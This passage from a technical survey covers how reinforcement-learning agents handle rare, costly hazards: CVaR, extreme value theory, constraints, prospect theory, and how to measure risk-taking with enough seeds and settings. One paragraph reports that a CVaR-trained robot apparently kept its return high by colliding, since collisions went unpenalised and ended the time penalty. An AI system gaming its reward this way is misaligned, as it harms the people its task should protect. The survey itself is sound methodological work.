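where the bracket equals 1 if the reward is below θ and 0 otherwise. The size of an accident does not appear in the step. In the gamble, the quantile at level 0.005 should equal −50. If it starts at +1 and α is 0.1, it falls by an average of 0.0005 per try and takes about 100,000 tries, including 1,000 accidents, to get there.

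The number of quantiles also matters. A common arrangement places them at the midpoints of equal shares of probability. With 32 quantiles, the lowest level is about 0.016, which is above the hazard's probability of 0.01, so all 32 settle at +1. The agent then accepts the gamble at L = 200, even with unlimited experience. With 200 quantiles, two settle at −L, and the average of all 200 equals the gamble's true expected value.

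Even a well-placed quantile is hard to estimate from a small sample. NS and colleagues use a standard result for its variance, which for N samples is approximately

τ(1 − τ) / (N · f²)

where f is the density of returns near the quantile, meaning how much probability lies around it. A thin tail has a low density, and the error grows as the density falls. For the 1% quantile with 10,000 samples, the standard error is about 1 if the density is 0.001 and about 100 if it is 0.00001. A criterion that depends on such an estimate may accept a danger or reject a safe action just by chance.

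### Borrowing the shape of the tail

NS and colleagues respond with extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with unusually large observations. One of its main theorems says that, for many distributions, the amount x by which a loss exceeds a high threshold approximately follows a generalised Pareto distribution:

P(excess ≤ x) = 1 − (1 + ξx/σ)^(−1/ξ)

The scale σ sets the typical size of the excess, and the shape ξ sets how quickly larger losses become rarer. The program has to estimate only these two numbers for each state and action, and the formula then extends to losses larger than any in the data. The method uses quantiles for the better 96% of returns and the fitted formula for the rest. The agent maximises CVaR over the worst 5%.

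The method did well in the tasks with probabilistic hazard zones. NS and colleagues also tested it on three simulated robots, where exceeding a limit on speed or body angle brought a penalty of 30 or 50 with probability 0.05 per step. The table compares their agents with the range of averages for three existing risk-averse methods.

| Robot | Steps beyond the limit, new method | Steps beyond the limit, others | Total reward, new method | Total reward, others |
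|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 2.9% | 17–41% | 1,502 | 638–1,522 |
| Hopper | 3.7% | 11–56% | 257 | 272–374 |
| Walker2d | 3.0% | 15–20% | 173 | 190–588 |

The new method kept within the limits far more often, but on Walker2d it earned less than a third of the best competing method's reward. Its learned distributions also fitted actual returns much better. On HalfCheetah, the average gap was 15, compared with 38 to 58 for the other methods.

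In a further experiment, on HalfCheetah, the team tightened the criterion from the worst 5% of outcomes to the worst 1%. With the new method, time beyond the limit fell from 2.9% to 1.0%, and the reward fell from 1,502 to 873. With two of the three older methods, time beyond the limit rose, in one case from 17% to 47%. The researchers suggest that these agents modelled the tail too poorly for a stricter setting to help. If so, they took risks because they misjudged the danger, even though the designer had asked for extreme caution.

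The method is sensitive to the threshold. When the formula covered the worst 10% of returns instead of the worst 4%, the HalfCheetah agents spent 35% of their steps beyond the limit, about as bad as with the older methods, but their CVaR rose from 157 to 184. In another test, with a penalty of random size, the new method had the fewest violations on HalfCheetah and the lowest CVaR of the four methods. An agent can score well on CVaR without avoiding the hazard, or avoid the hazard and still score poorly, so a study should report both CVaR and violations. These tests used only three trained agents per setting, and the results varied widely.

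The experiments also did not test a hazard as rare as 1%. As the penalty's probability fell from 0.10 to 0.05 and then 0.03, the share of time spent beyond the limit rose from 1.1% to 2.9% and then 6.4%. Part of that rise may be reasonable, since a rarer penalty of the same size reduces average reward by less. The example gamble would be harder still, because its losses are all the same size. If an agent has seen only 30 gains of 1, its data contain no smaller losses from which any formula could infer a loss of 50.

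In *Deep catastrophic-risk-aware reinforcement learning*, Pérez Mendoza and Godin (2026) extended a similar approach to neural networks that learn a policy directly. After checking it on a problem with a known solution, they applied it to hedging, where the agent trades to offset possible losses on a financial contract. In normal markets, agents trained with extreme value theory behaved much like those trained on ordinary CVaR estimates, but they lost less in extreme markets. This held for every training sample size tested.

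### Setting a limit instead of a price

Under all these criteria, a large enough gain can make up for harm. Geibel and Wysotzki object to this when the harm is an explosion at a chemical plant that could kill people. A constraint instead caps the expected total cost at a limit d.

A common way to train under a constraint is to subtract λ times the cost from the reward, raising λ when the measured cost is above the limit d and lowering it when the cost is below. When the hazard is rare, λ changes erratically. If each gamble has a 1% chance of an accident and each measurement covers 100 gambles, 37% of measurements show no accidents, and λ falls although the danger is unchanged.

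Suppose the reward counts only the gains of 1, and each accident counts as 1 toward a limit of 0.005 per opportunity. Always gambling causes 0.01 accidents per opportunity, which exceeds the limit. The best permitted policy gambles at random on half of all opportunities, whether L is 50 or 200, because neither the reward nor the limit depends on the size of the loss. Its hazardous-choice rate stays at 50% with exploration switched off, but an observer could easily mistake the random choices for exploration or for a failure to settle on one action.

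Geibel and Wysotzki constrain the probability of ever entering a fatal state. They turn it into an expected cost by giving a cost of 1 on a fatal ending and 0 otherwise, without discounting. The agent then learns two tables in parallel, Q for the return and Q̄ for the probability of a fatal ending, and chooses the action with the highest value of

ξ · Q(s, a) − Q̄(s, a)

The weight ξ starts at zero, so the agent first learns the safest policy it can find. The program then raises ξ in steps until the risk in some state exceeds the user's limit ω. In the example gamble, if gains count as reward and accidents are fatal, the agent switches from refusing to accepting at ξ = 0.01/0.99, or about 0.0101. This is equivalent to a penalty of 1/ξ = 99, the break-even loss. If ω is 0.005, the program stops before this point and the agent always refuses, because the algorithm considers only deterministic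 policies.

The first test was a six-by-six grid with dangerous cells along two edges, where 21% of moves went in a wrong direction. One of the two goals lay next to the danger. At ω = 0.13, the policy with the highest return exceeded the limit in two states. The safest policy exceeded it in none, and its average return was 0.442 instead of 0.46. The algorithm found an intermediate policy that met the limit in every state. Caution reduced the return only slightly in this grid because the other goal was safer to reach.

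The agent still needs accidents to learn Q̄. García and Fernández point out that it has to enter the fatal states repeatedly before it can estimate their probability. If the table of Q̄ values starts at zero, the estimated risk stays at zero until the first accident.

A limit on average cost can permit disasters. A policy with a 1% chance per episode of a disaster costing 1,000, and no cost otherwise, has the same average cost as a policy that costs 10 in every episode. A limit on the average cost of the worst 1% of episodes distinguishes the two, because that average is 1,000 for the first policy and 10 for the second. A limit on the probability of a fatal ending usually applies to one episode, so it can still allow a high risk over many episodes. At 1% per episode, the chance of at least one death in 100 episodes is 63%.

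### Agents that overweight small probabilities

Cumulative prospect theory, which Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman published in 1992, describes how people tend to choose under risk. It measures outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point, gives losses more weight than equal gains, and replaces probabilities with decision weights that exaggerate rare events. With Tversky and Kahneman's estimates, a gain x is worth x^0.88 and a loss x is worth −2.25 · x^0.88. The decision weight is

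w(p) = p^δ / (p^δ + (1 − p)^δ)^(1/δ)

where δ is 0.61 for gains and 0.69 for losses.

With the reference point at 0, the accident's weight is 0.040, four times its true probability, and the weight of the gain is 0.91. At L = 50 the gamble is worth 0.91 − 2.79 = −1.88, so the agent refuses it, as it would for any loss above about 14. If the reference point is instead the usual gain of 1, the safe action counts as a certain loss of 1, and the agent accepts the gamble for losses up to about 38. The agent has the correct accident probability and the same risk parameters in both cases.

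*Risk-sensitive reinforcement learning* obtains similar behaviour by applying a curved utility function to the surprise in Q-learning, which generalises Mihatsch and Neuneier's two weights. Markowitz and colleagues instead apply full prospect theory to the return of a whole episode. They first train a neural network to maximise expected reward. Then they retrain only its last layer, trying small random changes to that layer's parameters and moving them in the direction that raises the prospect-theory value.

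Their robot crosses an area with ten pedestrians who cannot see it. It earns a reward of up to 1 for progress towards its goal and pays a small penalty for time. A collision ends the episode but carries no penalty of its own. The team retrained the last layer for each of three objectives and tested each resulting agent 5,000 times. In the table, "Worst 1%" is the return below which the worst 1% of episodes fall.

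| Objective | Reached goal, 10 pedestrians | Mean return | Worst 1% | Reached goal, 11–15 pedestrians | Worst 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average return | 29.4% | 0.418 | −0.172 | 18.8% | −0.066 |
| CVaR, worst 25% | 2.8% | 0.262 | −0.029 | 1.8% | −0.020 |
| Prospect theory | 34.3% | 0.432 | −0.085 | 24.0% | −0.123 |

Markowitz and colleagues conclude that the prospect-theory agent has fewer bad outcomes because it moves more deliberately, and that its advantage persists in bigger crowds. The success rates support this, but in the bigger crowds the prospect-theory agent's worst 1% of outcomes are worse than those of the agent trained on the average.

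The prospect-theory agent also has a higher mean return than the agent trained to maximise the mean. That should not happen if both had found the best policy for their objective, so some of the difference probably comes from imperfect training. The reported errors cover only the test episodes and don't measure how much the results would change if the team retrained the agents.

The CVaR agent had the highest returns in the worst 1% of episodes, but it almost never reached the goal. Its episodes were the shortest, so most of its failures were probably collisions. In this task, returns are low when an episode runs long with little progress, and a collision stops the time penalty. The agent may therefore have protected its return by crashing, just as a badly designed reward can make early death attractive. A risk-averse criterion guards against outcomes that the reward penalizes, and this reward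 did not penalize collisions.

The blog post *Human and AI differences in decision making under risk* (Velez, 2026) gives an informal example in which two agents each cross a grid above a cliff while random gusts push them down a row. One agent uses REINFORCE, a standard algorithm that maximises expected return, and the other maximises a prospect-theory value.

In the first experiment, each step carried a penalty of 1, a fall carried a penalty of 30, and a gust came on 10% of steps. REINFORCE took a middle path 57% of the time. The prospect-theory agent took the safest path 58% of the time without extra weight on losses and 79% of the time with it. A language model took the safest path 70% of the time on the same task. In the second experiment, even a fall earned a reward of 5, and reaching the goal earned 100. REINFORCE always took the riskiest path, while the prospect-theory agent took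 a safer one 89% of the time.

The third experiment reversed the pattern and showed that a prospect-theory agent is not necessarily cautious. REINFORCE always took the safe path, while the prospect-theory agent took the risky one 28% of the time. Velez had set the prospect-theory agent's reference point near the best result of the risky path, so the agent counted the safe path as a loss.

Velez trained between 4 and 16 agents per setting and chose the rewards, grids and reference points to bring out these effects. The hazard was also common, with a 10% chance of a gust per step, so about half of all seven-step walks along the edge end in a fall. He warns that the algorithm gives every step of an episode the same distorted score, which makes it harder to learn which decisions mattered. He also doubts that prospect theory is the best way to match human behaviour.

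### Choosing a criterion

Two criteria that give the same result for one gamble can give very different results for another. Each criterion in the table is set so that the agent is indifferent to the example gamble at L = 50. The table then shows the largest loss the agent accepts under that criterion when the hazard's probability is lowered to 0.001.

| Criterion | Setting | Largest accepted loss at p = 0.001 |
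|---|---|---|
| Expected return, for comparison | none | 999 |
| CVaR | worst 51% | 509 |
| Unequal surprises | κ = 0.33 | 505 |
| Mean minus k times variance | k = 0.019 | 204 |
| Exponential utility | β = 0.024 | 132 |

Of these methods, exponential utility gives the most weight to losses that are both very rare and very large. It suits a designer who cares most about catastrophe, provided the program can handle the enormous numbers that such losses produce. CVaR is easier to explain and its setting is easy to interpret, but the designer has to decide whether to apply it to a step or to a whole episode. Unequal weighting needs the fewest changes to an existing Q-learning program. Variance is a poor choice for rare hazards because it also penalizes rare gains.

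If the owner can put a price on the harm, the best choice may be to include that price in the reward and keep the agent risk-neutral. Over many independent gambles at L = 50, an agent that refuses gives up an average of 0.49 per gamble, and this brings no benefit to an owner who can absorb the occasional loss of 50. Risk aversion makes more sense when a single loss could end the project, or when the designer does not trust the estimate of p. If no price is acceptable, as with deaths, a limit on the probability of the harm is a more direct way to express the aim, and the designer should set it for the system's whole period of use.

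Worst-case rules are appropriate only when a harmless action is always available and taking it barely reduces the agent's performance. Otherwise they tend to stop the agent from doing its job, because almost every useful action could conceivably end in disaster.

The amount of data limits how strict a setting can be and still be useful. With 1,000 episodes per batch, CVaR over the worst 0.1% depends on about one episode, and a stricter setting mostly adds noise. In a simulator, the designer can make the hazard more frequent and correct the distribution with importance weights before tightening the criterion. If the agent still takes the gamble with exploration off, the experimenter can compute the criterion from the true probabilities and check whether the gamble scores higher than the safe option. If it does, the setting is too lenient; otherwise, the agent's estimates are wrong.

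## Measuring risk-taking across parameter settings

To find out how a parameter affects risk-taking, an experimenter trains agents at several settings and compares their behaviour. When a hazard is rare, the agents' choices are a much better measure than the number of accidents. If the hazard occurs once in a hundred tries, the number of accidents depends so heavily on luck that it may not reflect even a complete change in behaviour.

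### What to record

At each setting, the experimenter trains several agents with different seeds, the numbers that fix the random choices in a training run. The experimenter then freezes each policy by switching off learning and exploration, and gives it many new opportunities to take the hazardous action. The main measures are the hazardous-choice rate and the accident rate, the share of opportunities on which the hazard occurs. The average return and the CVaR show how caution or risk-taking affected the agent's rewards.

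Measuring CVaR takes more data than it appears to. *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (2026) points out that, for measures of this kind, the number of extreme outcomes in each run matters more than the number of runs. If a frozen agent takes the example gamble 1,000 times at L = 50, it has about ten accidents, give or take six. The measured CVaR over the worst 5% can therefore fall between about −15 and −3, although the true value is −9.2. An experimenter who knows p and L can avoid this noise by calculating CVaR from the agent's choices.

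Accidents during training need to be counted separately, because agents that end up equally safe can cause very different amounts of damage while learning. Tomilin and colleagues measured how far each method's cost exceeded the limit, averaged over all of training. In one task, where a simulated humanoid had to stay below a speed limit, three of the four methods broke the cost limit during training, although all four met it at the end. One of the three exceeded it by an average of more than 100%.

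Freezing an agent only once can also give an unrepresentative result. *Temporal-Causal Inference for Reinforcement Learning via Automata Learning* (2026) reports the returns of frozen policies at the last 20 of 501 checkpoints. The typical standard deviation within one training run was between 5 and 21 points for deep Q-networks and at most 0.6 for the paper's own method. An experimenter should therefore freeze each agent at several points near the end of training and report the results from all of them.

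### Finding the switching point

An agent that takes the gamble at L = 50 might be risk-neutral, or it might take any gamble at all. The experimenter can find out by raising the safe reward until the agent switches to the safe action. A risk-neutral agent with accurate estimates switches when the safe reward exceeds this gamble's expected value of 0.49. A risk-averse agent switches at a lower reward, and a risk-seeking agent at a higher one. The distance between the switching point and 0.49 measures the strength of the risk attitude in units of reward. An agent that gives bad surprises three times the weight of good ones (κ = 0.5) switches at −0.5, so it would accept a certain loss of up to 0.5 to avoid a gamble with a positive expected value.

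One environment can test many payoffs at once, for example with 21 states whose safe payoffs run from −1 to +1 in steps of 0.1. But an agent that chooses its own actions rarely gambles where the safe payoff is high, so its estimates of the gamble are less accurate in those states. Forcing it to gamble on a fixed share of training steps gives it similar evidence about every state. If a frozen agent still takes the gamble over a safe payoff of 0.6 but refuses it over 0.3, its estimates differ by chance between states, and it has no single switching point.

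To tell a preference from a mistake, the experimenter needs both the switching point and the agent's estimate of the gamble's average outcome. This estimate is the Q-value in ordinary Q-learning, or the separate plain average if the learning rule distorts the Q-value. The table shows four agents facing the gamble at L = 50, where the true average is 0.49.

| Estimated average | Switching point | Interpretation |
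|---|---|---|
| 0.49 | 0.49 | Accurate and risk-neutral |
| 0.95 | 0.95 | Underestimates the danger, risk-neutral |
| 0.49 | 0.10 | Accurate and risk-averse |
| 0.95 | 0.49 | Underestimates the danger, risk-averse |

The agent in the last row makes the same choices as the one in the first because its caution offsets the error in its estimate. If more experience corrected that estimate, the agent would become too cautious.

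In longer tasks, the true value of the hazardous action depends on what the agent does afterward. The experimenter can estimate this value by repeatedly forcing the action and then letting the frozen policy continue. If outcomes vary as much as in the example gamble, estimating the value to within 0.1 takes about 9,900 runs. Importance sampling with a simulated hazard rate of one half reduces this to about 850.

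### Counting choices instead of accidents

Suppose a frozen agent has no accidents in n independent opportunities. If its true accident rate is q, the probability of that result is (1 − q)ⁿ. Setting this to 0.05 and solving for q gives approximately

q = 3/n

which is the highest rate still compatible with the result at 95% confidence. After 1,000 opportunities without an accident, the rate could still be 0.3%. After 100, it could be 3%, three times the accident rate of an agent that always takes the example gamble.

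An agent's choices give a much more precise estimate of its accident rate than its accidents do. With exploration off and p known, the expected accident rate is the hazardous-choice rate times p. Suppose p is 1%, and an agent makes the hazardous choice on 500 of 1,000 opportunities and has five accidents. The estimated accident rate is between about 0.16% and 1.2% based on the accidents alone, and between 0.47% and 0.53% based on the choices. The experimenter would need about 200 times as many opportunities to get the same precision from accidents.

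Counting choices has a similar advantage when comparing two settings. An experimenter who wants an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the hazardous-choice rate from 50% to 40% needs about 390 opportunities per setting when counting choices and about 70,000 when counting accidents. Counting choices still takes a reasonable number of trials. *RoboLab* (2026), a set of simulated robot tasks, gives the margin of error for a success rate near 50% as about 30 percentage points after ten episodes and 10 points after a hundred.

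These calculations assume that each opportunity gives new information, which is often false for a frozen policy. In a single state, a policy without exploration makes the same choice every time, so its hazardous-choice rate is either 0% or 100%, and a thousand opportunities provide no more information than one. They also provide no information about what another training run would produce, so estimating more precisely how the agents a setting tends to produce will behave requires more seeds.

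### The elixir experiment

Malfaz and Salichs tested their method for avoiding risky actions in a text-based role-playing game. Their agent has three needs (hunger, thirst and weakness) that grow over time or as it moves. Food, water and medicine each satisfy one need. An elixir satisfies all three 95% of the time, but 5% of the time it is poisonous and raises each need by 4 units. The agent's wellbeing is 100 minus the sum of its needs, and its reward is the change in wellbeing, so poisoning reduces the reward by 12.

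For each action, the agent stores the ordinary Q-value and a second value, Q_worst, which records the worst result so far. It ranks actions by

Q_fear(s, a) = β · Q(s, a) + (1 − β) · Q_worst(s, a)

whenever Q_worst is at or below a threshold, and by the ordinary Q-value otherwise. The daring factor β runs from 0, where the agent judges every action below the threshold by its worst result alone, to 1, which is ordinary Q-learning.

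The agent first learned for 45,000 steps with γ = 0.8, while its exploration decreased and learning rate fell from 0.3 to 0. Malfaz and Salichs then froze both tables of values and ran the agent for another 30,000 steps, lowering β every 5,000 steps. The intervals in the last column come from the standard exact method for proportions.

| Daring factor β | Elixir drinks | Poisonings | 95% interval for poisonings per drink |
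|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 68 | 2 | 0.4–10% |
| 0.9 | 68 | 3 | 0.9–12% |
| 0.8 | 21 | 2 | 1–30% |
| 0.7 | 0 | 0 | none |
| 0.6 | 0 | 0 | none |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0 | none |

Between β = 1 and β = 0.8, the number of drinks fell by more than two thirds while the number of poisonings stayed at two. Someone who counted only poisonings would have seen no effect of the daring factor until β reached 0.7, where there were none. The agent's choices show that it had stopped drinking at that setting, but the absence of poisonings alone would have been weak evidence of a change, because an agent that drinks 21 times escapes poisoning about a third of the time.

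The design separates preference from the other explanations well. Learning and exploration were off and the stored values stayed the same, so only the change in β could have stopped the agent from drinking. Ignorance of the danger probably does not explain the drinking at β = 1 either. When the agent's thirst is 2, water brings a gain of 2, but the elixir has a higher expected immediate reward once the other two needs total more than about 0.74. Weakness alone reaches that level after 15 moves.

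The drop from 68 drinks to 0 also came in steps, because a frozen agent changes its behaviour only when β is low enough to reverse the ranking of two actions. At β = 0.8, the agent already preferred food when it was hungry, but when it was thirsty, the values of water and elixir were so close that it still sometimes chose the elixir. When weakness was its main need, it preferred medicine at every β.

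These results come from one training run. Malfaz and Salichs say they used a single run so that they could analyse the agent's behaviour in detail. Another run might have reached zero drinks at 0.8 or 0.6. After several experiments, they also set the threshold to −12, exactly the size of the harm. A designer who does not know how bad the hazard is cannot do this, and a threshold set too low would make the agent ignore the hazard. The reward also understates the harm, because after a poisoning the agent is rewarded for regaining the lost wellbeing when it eats, drinks and takes medicine, although discounting at γ = 0.8 reduces the effect of this later reward.

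A value of β chosen for one task does not carry over to others. In the example gamble at L = 50, an agent with accurate averages that has had at least one accident refuses unless β is above 0.990. If the hazard's probability fell from one in a hundred to one in a billion, this threshold would fall only to 0.980, because a single accident sets the worst value to −50. The β needed to accept the gamble therefore depends strongly on how bad the worst outcome was and hardly at all on how likely it is.

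### Learning rate and exploration

For a frozen risk-neutral agent, the correct choice depends on the probability and size of the loss, the safe payoff and the discount factor. It does not depend on the learning rate or, for Q-learning, on how much the agent explored. If the agent's choice changes with either of these, its estimates are wrong at some settings.

The learning rate determines how quickly an accident fades from the Q-value. Exploration also affects risk-taking, even after the experimenter switches it off. After an accident, the agent with α = 0.1 avoids the gamble until enough safe tries have pulled the gamble's Q-value back above zero. The more it explores, the sooner it makes those tries. The table shows the probability that an agent frozen at a random moment of a long training run would always take the gamble.

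| Exploration rate ε during training | Always gambles at L = 50 | Always gambles at L = 200 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 3% | 1% |
| 0.1 | 22% | 13% |
| 0.5 | 64% | 49% |

All of these agents are risk-neutral, although the last column alone might suggest that exploration makes agents risk-seeking. Those that explore more have recovered sooner from their last accident, which at L = 200 leads to the wrong result.

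The length of training can mislead in the same way. *SoK* (2026), a review of reinforcement learning for computer security, trained an agent to defend a simulated network and changed one setting at a time. Each change drastically affected performance. But the agents with a different learning rate or discount factor were still improving when training stopped at 2.5 million steps, so part of the difference may reflect how fast they learned.

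### Discounting that looks like risk-seeking

Delaying a loss can reverse a risk-neutral agent's choice even when γ is close to 1. If the loss of 200 arrives 100 steps after the gamble, the expected discounted loss at γ = 0.99 is 0.01 × 200 × 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 0.73. This is less than the expected gain of 0.99, so the agent accepts the gamble. An observer who adds up the undiscounted rewards would call the agent risk-seeking.

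The agent's choice changes at a discount factor γ of about 0.993. This lies between two common settings, so a study that tested only those two would find a hazardous-choice rate of 100% at 0.99 and 0% at 0.995. To find the cause, the experimenter can calculate the true value of each option with the agent's own discount factor. If the gamble still ranks higher, the agent has made no error, and the designer should raise γ or penalize the harm at the moment of the choice.

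Discounting can also create a real preference for uncertain timing. At γ = 0.95, a reward of 1 that arrives after 15 steps is worth 0.46. If it is equally likely to arrive immediately or after 30 steps, the average delay is the same but the expected value is 0.61. *Risk preference as an outcome of evolutionarily adaptive learning mechanisms* (Homma and Takezawa, 2024) cites earlier modelling that uses this effect to explain why animals often prefer variable delays.

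Tomilin and colleagues found that discounting strongly affected risk-taking in PPOSauté, a method that shows the agent how much of its permitted cost remains. When the discount on the remaining budget was 0.95, costs reached 84 to 102 in three tasks, far above the limit of 25. At 0.999, costs fell to between 0.2 and 11, and the agent's reward was negative in two of the tasks. Studies that set this discount differently would therefore disagree about whether the same algorithm is reckless or timid, and few readers would associate the dis­count with risk.

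### Varying the probability and size of the loss

Experiments should vary the hazard's probability, p, and the loss it causes, L, in the same grid. The points where a frozen agent switches from accepting the risk to refusing it show which risk criterion describes its behavior. If the largest loss it accepts rises tenfold whenever p falls tenfold, the agent behaves as though it ranks actions by expected return. If that loss rises much more slowly, the agent gives extra weight to large losses.

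A lower p also gives the agent fewer accidents to learn from. A fair comparison of p = 0.001 with p = 0.01 therefore requires ten times as much training at p = 0.001, with the same share of forced tries in both settings.

Constraining an agent's cost can completely hide a parameter's effect on risk. In Tomilin and colleagues' tests of three constrained methods, costs stayed close to the cost limit under most settings, as intended, but the settings affected the reward. Tightening the limit on how far each update could change the policy raised the reward in a block-pushing task from 25–34 to about 81. An experimenter who varied that setting and looked only at cost would conclude that it hardly mattered.

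### Learning too little from losses

Some agents keep taking a bad gamble even after plenty of experience because their learning rule discards part of the evidence. Broekens and Baarslag (2014), in *Optimistic Risk Perception in the Temporal Difference error*, simulated this as a model of human gambling. Their agents moved through a T-shaped maze in which one arm always gave a reward of 0.2. The other gave −0.2 with probability 0.9 and 0.8 with probability 0.1, for an average reward of −0.1.

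The agents learned the value of each location by one of three rules. The realistic rule averages over the actions the agent actually takes and everything that can follow from them. The action-control rule assumes that the agent will take the best action but still averages over its possible outcomes, much as Q-learning does. The outcome-control rule assumes that the agent will also get the best outcome:

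V(s) = max over a and s′ of (r + γ · V(s′))

Broekens and Baarslag ran 5,000 agents with each rule, and each agent took 5,000 actions. Agents with the first two rules did not develop a gambling habit. Agents with the outcome-control rule came to prefer the losing arm, and their average reward fell as more of them discovered the occasional win. Adding a punishment just before the gamble only delayed this.

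When the stakes rose to a loss of 2 and a win of 17, with the average payoff still −0.1, the agents split into two groups. Most almost never gambled, while a small share gambled more than 900 times. According to Broekens and Baarslag, agents developed the habit only if they won on their first try. An average over all agents would describe neither group, so a study should report the distribution of the hazardous-choice rate across seeds as well as its mean.

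These agents overestimate the gamble. The outcome-control rule assigns the losing arm a value of 0.8, the size of its win, although the arm's true average is −0.1. Longer training cannot correct this error because the rule never uses the losses. The rule would assign the example gamble a value of +1 whether L was 50 or 200.

The rule is also extreme. When the researchers tried a milder one that only exaggerates the probability of good outcomes, gambling depended on the payoffs and did not appear in the standard maze. They acknowledge that they did not test how the results depend on the learning rate or discount factor. Their gamble also combines frequent small losses with a rare large win, so it is more direct evidence of how a rule can overrate wins than of how an agent treats a rare disaster.

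### Separate learning rates for gains and losses

Homma and Takezawa asked which learning rates would evolve if agents learned at different speeds from good and bad surprises. In each simulation, agents chose repeatedly between two options whose payoffs followed bell-shaped distributions, one wider than the other. The more successful agents left more offspring, which inherited their learning rates. The narrower, safer option had the higher average payoff in half of the tasks, and the riskier option did in the other half.

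After 5,000 generations in a single task, nearly all agents chose the better option. The average learning rate for bad surprises rose to between 0.63 and 0.93 when the safe option was better, and usually fell below 0.25 when the risky option was better. The learning rate for good surprises affected the agents' choices much less.

When agents faced four different tasks in a lifetime, including both kinds, their learning rate for bad surprises settled between 0.13 and 0.32 on average, lower than their rate for good ones. These agents did well in both kinds of task. The rate was low enough that they didn't abandon a good risky option after one bad result, but high enough to steer them away from a bad one.

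The researchers then tested the evolved agents on pairs of options with equal average payoffs, so any consistent choice would look like a risk attitude. More agents chose the safer option when payoffs were mostly gains, and more chose the riskier one when payoffs were mostly losses. In any given task, most agents chose the same option almost every time. None was programmed with a risk criterion, so these apparent attitudes came from how the agents had learned.

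The two learning rates may not be necessary. Homma and Takezawa report that agents with a single rate performed about as well and showed the same pattern on the equal-average tests. They suggest that their tasks may have been too simple to show a difference between the two designs.

Their tasks also contained no rare disasters, and a learning rate that works well in them can fail in the example gamble. With L = 200 and learning rates of 0.2 for bad surprises (within the evolved range) and 0.5 for good ones, an accident lowers the Q-value from 1 to about −39, but six safe outcomes bring it back above zero. The Q-value settles at an average of +0.19, although the gamble's true value is −1.01. Choosing the gamble would count as risk-seeking if the agent was designed to learn this way, but as an unintended error if the designer picked the two rates only to speed up learning.

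### How many seeds

The number of seeds depends on how much the trained agents differ. *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* recommends a small pilot of perhaps ten seeds to estimate this before choosing the final number. For an 80% chance of detecting a difference Δ between two settings, a standard approximation for the number of seeds per setting is

n = 16 · (s/Δ)²

where s is the standard deviation between seeds. If s is five percentage points, the study needs 16 seeds per setting to detect a difference of five points, 44 for three points and 100 for two.

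When each frozen agent either always gambles or never does, results vary much more between seeds. An experimenter would need about 280 seeds per setting to distinguish the 22% and 13% in the table for ε = 0.1. With five seeds at L = 50, there is a 29% chance that all five agents refuse the gamble. Using the same seeds at both settings can reduce the noise, because the agents being compared then start from the same random state. *Temporal-Causal Inference for Reinforcement Learning via Automata Learning* does this with 50 shared seeds.

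The rule of 3/n also applies to seeds. If none of 50 training runs produces an agent that gambles, up to about 6% of future runs still might, at 95% confidence. That paper gives 7.1% for 0 in 50 because its interval splits the 5% error between both ends. With ten seeds, the exact one-sided limit is 26%, so ten well-behaved agents are still consistent with one run in four producing a dangerous one.

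Published studies often use fewer seeds. According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026), Agarwal and colleagues found in 2021 that comparisons based on five runs per game could show a nonexistent improvement more than half the time. Tomilin and colleagues trained every method with 20 seeds and measured how the margin of error shrank as they added seeds. The margin averaged about 90% of the mean score with two seeds, 40% with three and 22% with five. In two tasks it was narrower with three seeds than with 20, because the first three runs happened to have similar scores. They settled on ten seeds, which still left a margin of about 30% in the hardest tasks.

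For skewed results, *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) recommends bootstrap intervals, computed by repeatedly resampling the observed scores. These work poorly when the important result is missing from the sample. If no seed produced a gambler, no resample contains one either, and the interval for the hazardous-choice rate runs from 0% to 0%. The 3/n limit still gives an upper bound above zero in this case.

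Agarwal and colleagues also proposed the interquartile mean, which drops the top and bottom quarters of runs before averaging. It is useful for comparing typical performance but unsuitable for rare hazards. If 13% of agents always gamble and the rest never do, the interquartile mean of their gambling rates is zero.

One seed can be enough for a narrower question. *What Broke & Why* (2026) defends using a single seed when many measurements within one run bound the error, but not when the claim is about the effect of training. By the same reasoning, testing one frozen agent can show where that agent switches, but not where other agents trained the same way would.

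### How many settings

Extra seeds do not help much if a study tries too few settings. *JumpStart Your Policy Learning with Lessons from 160,000 Training Runs* (Omi, Bae and colleagues, 2026) compared variation between settings with variation between seeds in agents trained on fixed sets of recorded experience. Results varied more between settings in 92% of the combinations of algorithm and dataset. Among the best quarter of settings, variation between settings and between seeds was about equal. Most of the improvement in robot-control tasks came within the first 25 to 50 settings, although the ranking of algorithms took longer to stabilise. Agents that explore for themselves may differ more between seeds, since chance also determines what experience they get.

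The choice of environments also affects how sensitive an agent appears to be to its parameter settings. *The Cross-environment Hyperparameter Setting Benchmark for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) shows that deep Q-networks appear insensitive to the size of their learning steps in three classic control tasks, but not when a fourth task, a simulated moon landing, is added. No single step size worked well in most of the environments tested.

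In *A Method for Evaluating Hyperparameter Sensitivity in Reinforcement Learning*, Adkins, Bowling and White (2024) measure this dependence by taking the average score when each environment has its own best setting and subtracting the average score of the best single setting for all environments. Suppose one setting scores 1.0 at L = 50 and 0.4 at L = 200, while another scores 0.5 and 0.9. Tuning separately gives an average of 0.95, but using either setting for both environments gives 0.70, so the sensitivity is 0.25. They tested 625 settings of the PPO algorithm, with 200 runs of each. Several changes to PPO that improved its tuned performance also made it more dependent on tuning.

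Tuning the settings separately for each value of L would also mix up the effects of L with those of the settings. The experimenter should keep the settings fixed when comparing L = 50 with L = 200, then repeat the comparison at other settings. A practical plan is to screen about 40 settings with five seeds each, then retrain the five most informative with 50 new seeds each. This takes about 450 training runs per value of L, which is easy for a small grid and feasible in a fast simulator.

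Choosing settings by their measured return can favor agents that gamble and happen to avoid accidents. Suppose 20 of the 40 settings produce agents that always take the gamble at L = 200, and the experimenter tests each on 100 opportunities. A gambling agent loses 101 on average, but it has a 37% chance of avoiding any accident and scoring +100, while an agent that always refuses scores 0. At least one of the 20 gamblers will almost certainly avoid every accident and get the highest score. To avoid selecting for luck, the experimenter should score each agent by the true expected value of its choices.

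## Comparing agents with animals, people and language models

An experimenter who builds a simulated hazard knows how likely it is and how much harm it does, and can read the agent's estimates from the program. With a mouse or a person, the experimenter sees only the choices. A comparison can show that an agent behaves differently from a living creature, but it is weak evidence about their attitudes to danger unless both face the same harm and have similar knowledge.

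### Mice, agents and a pursuing robot

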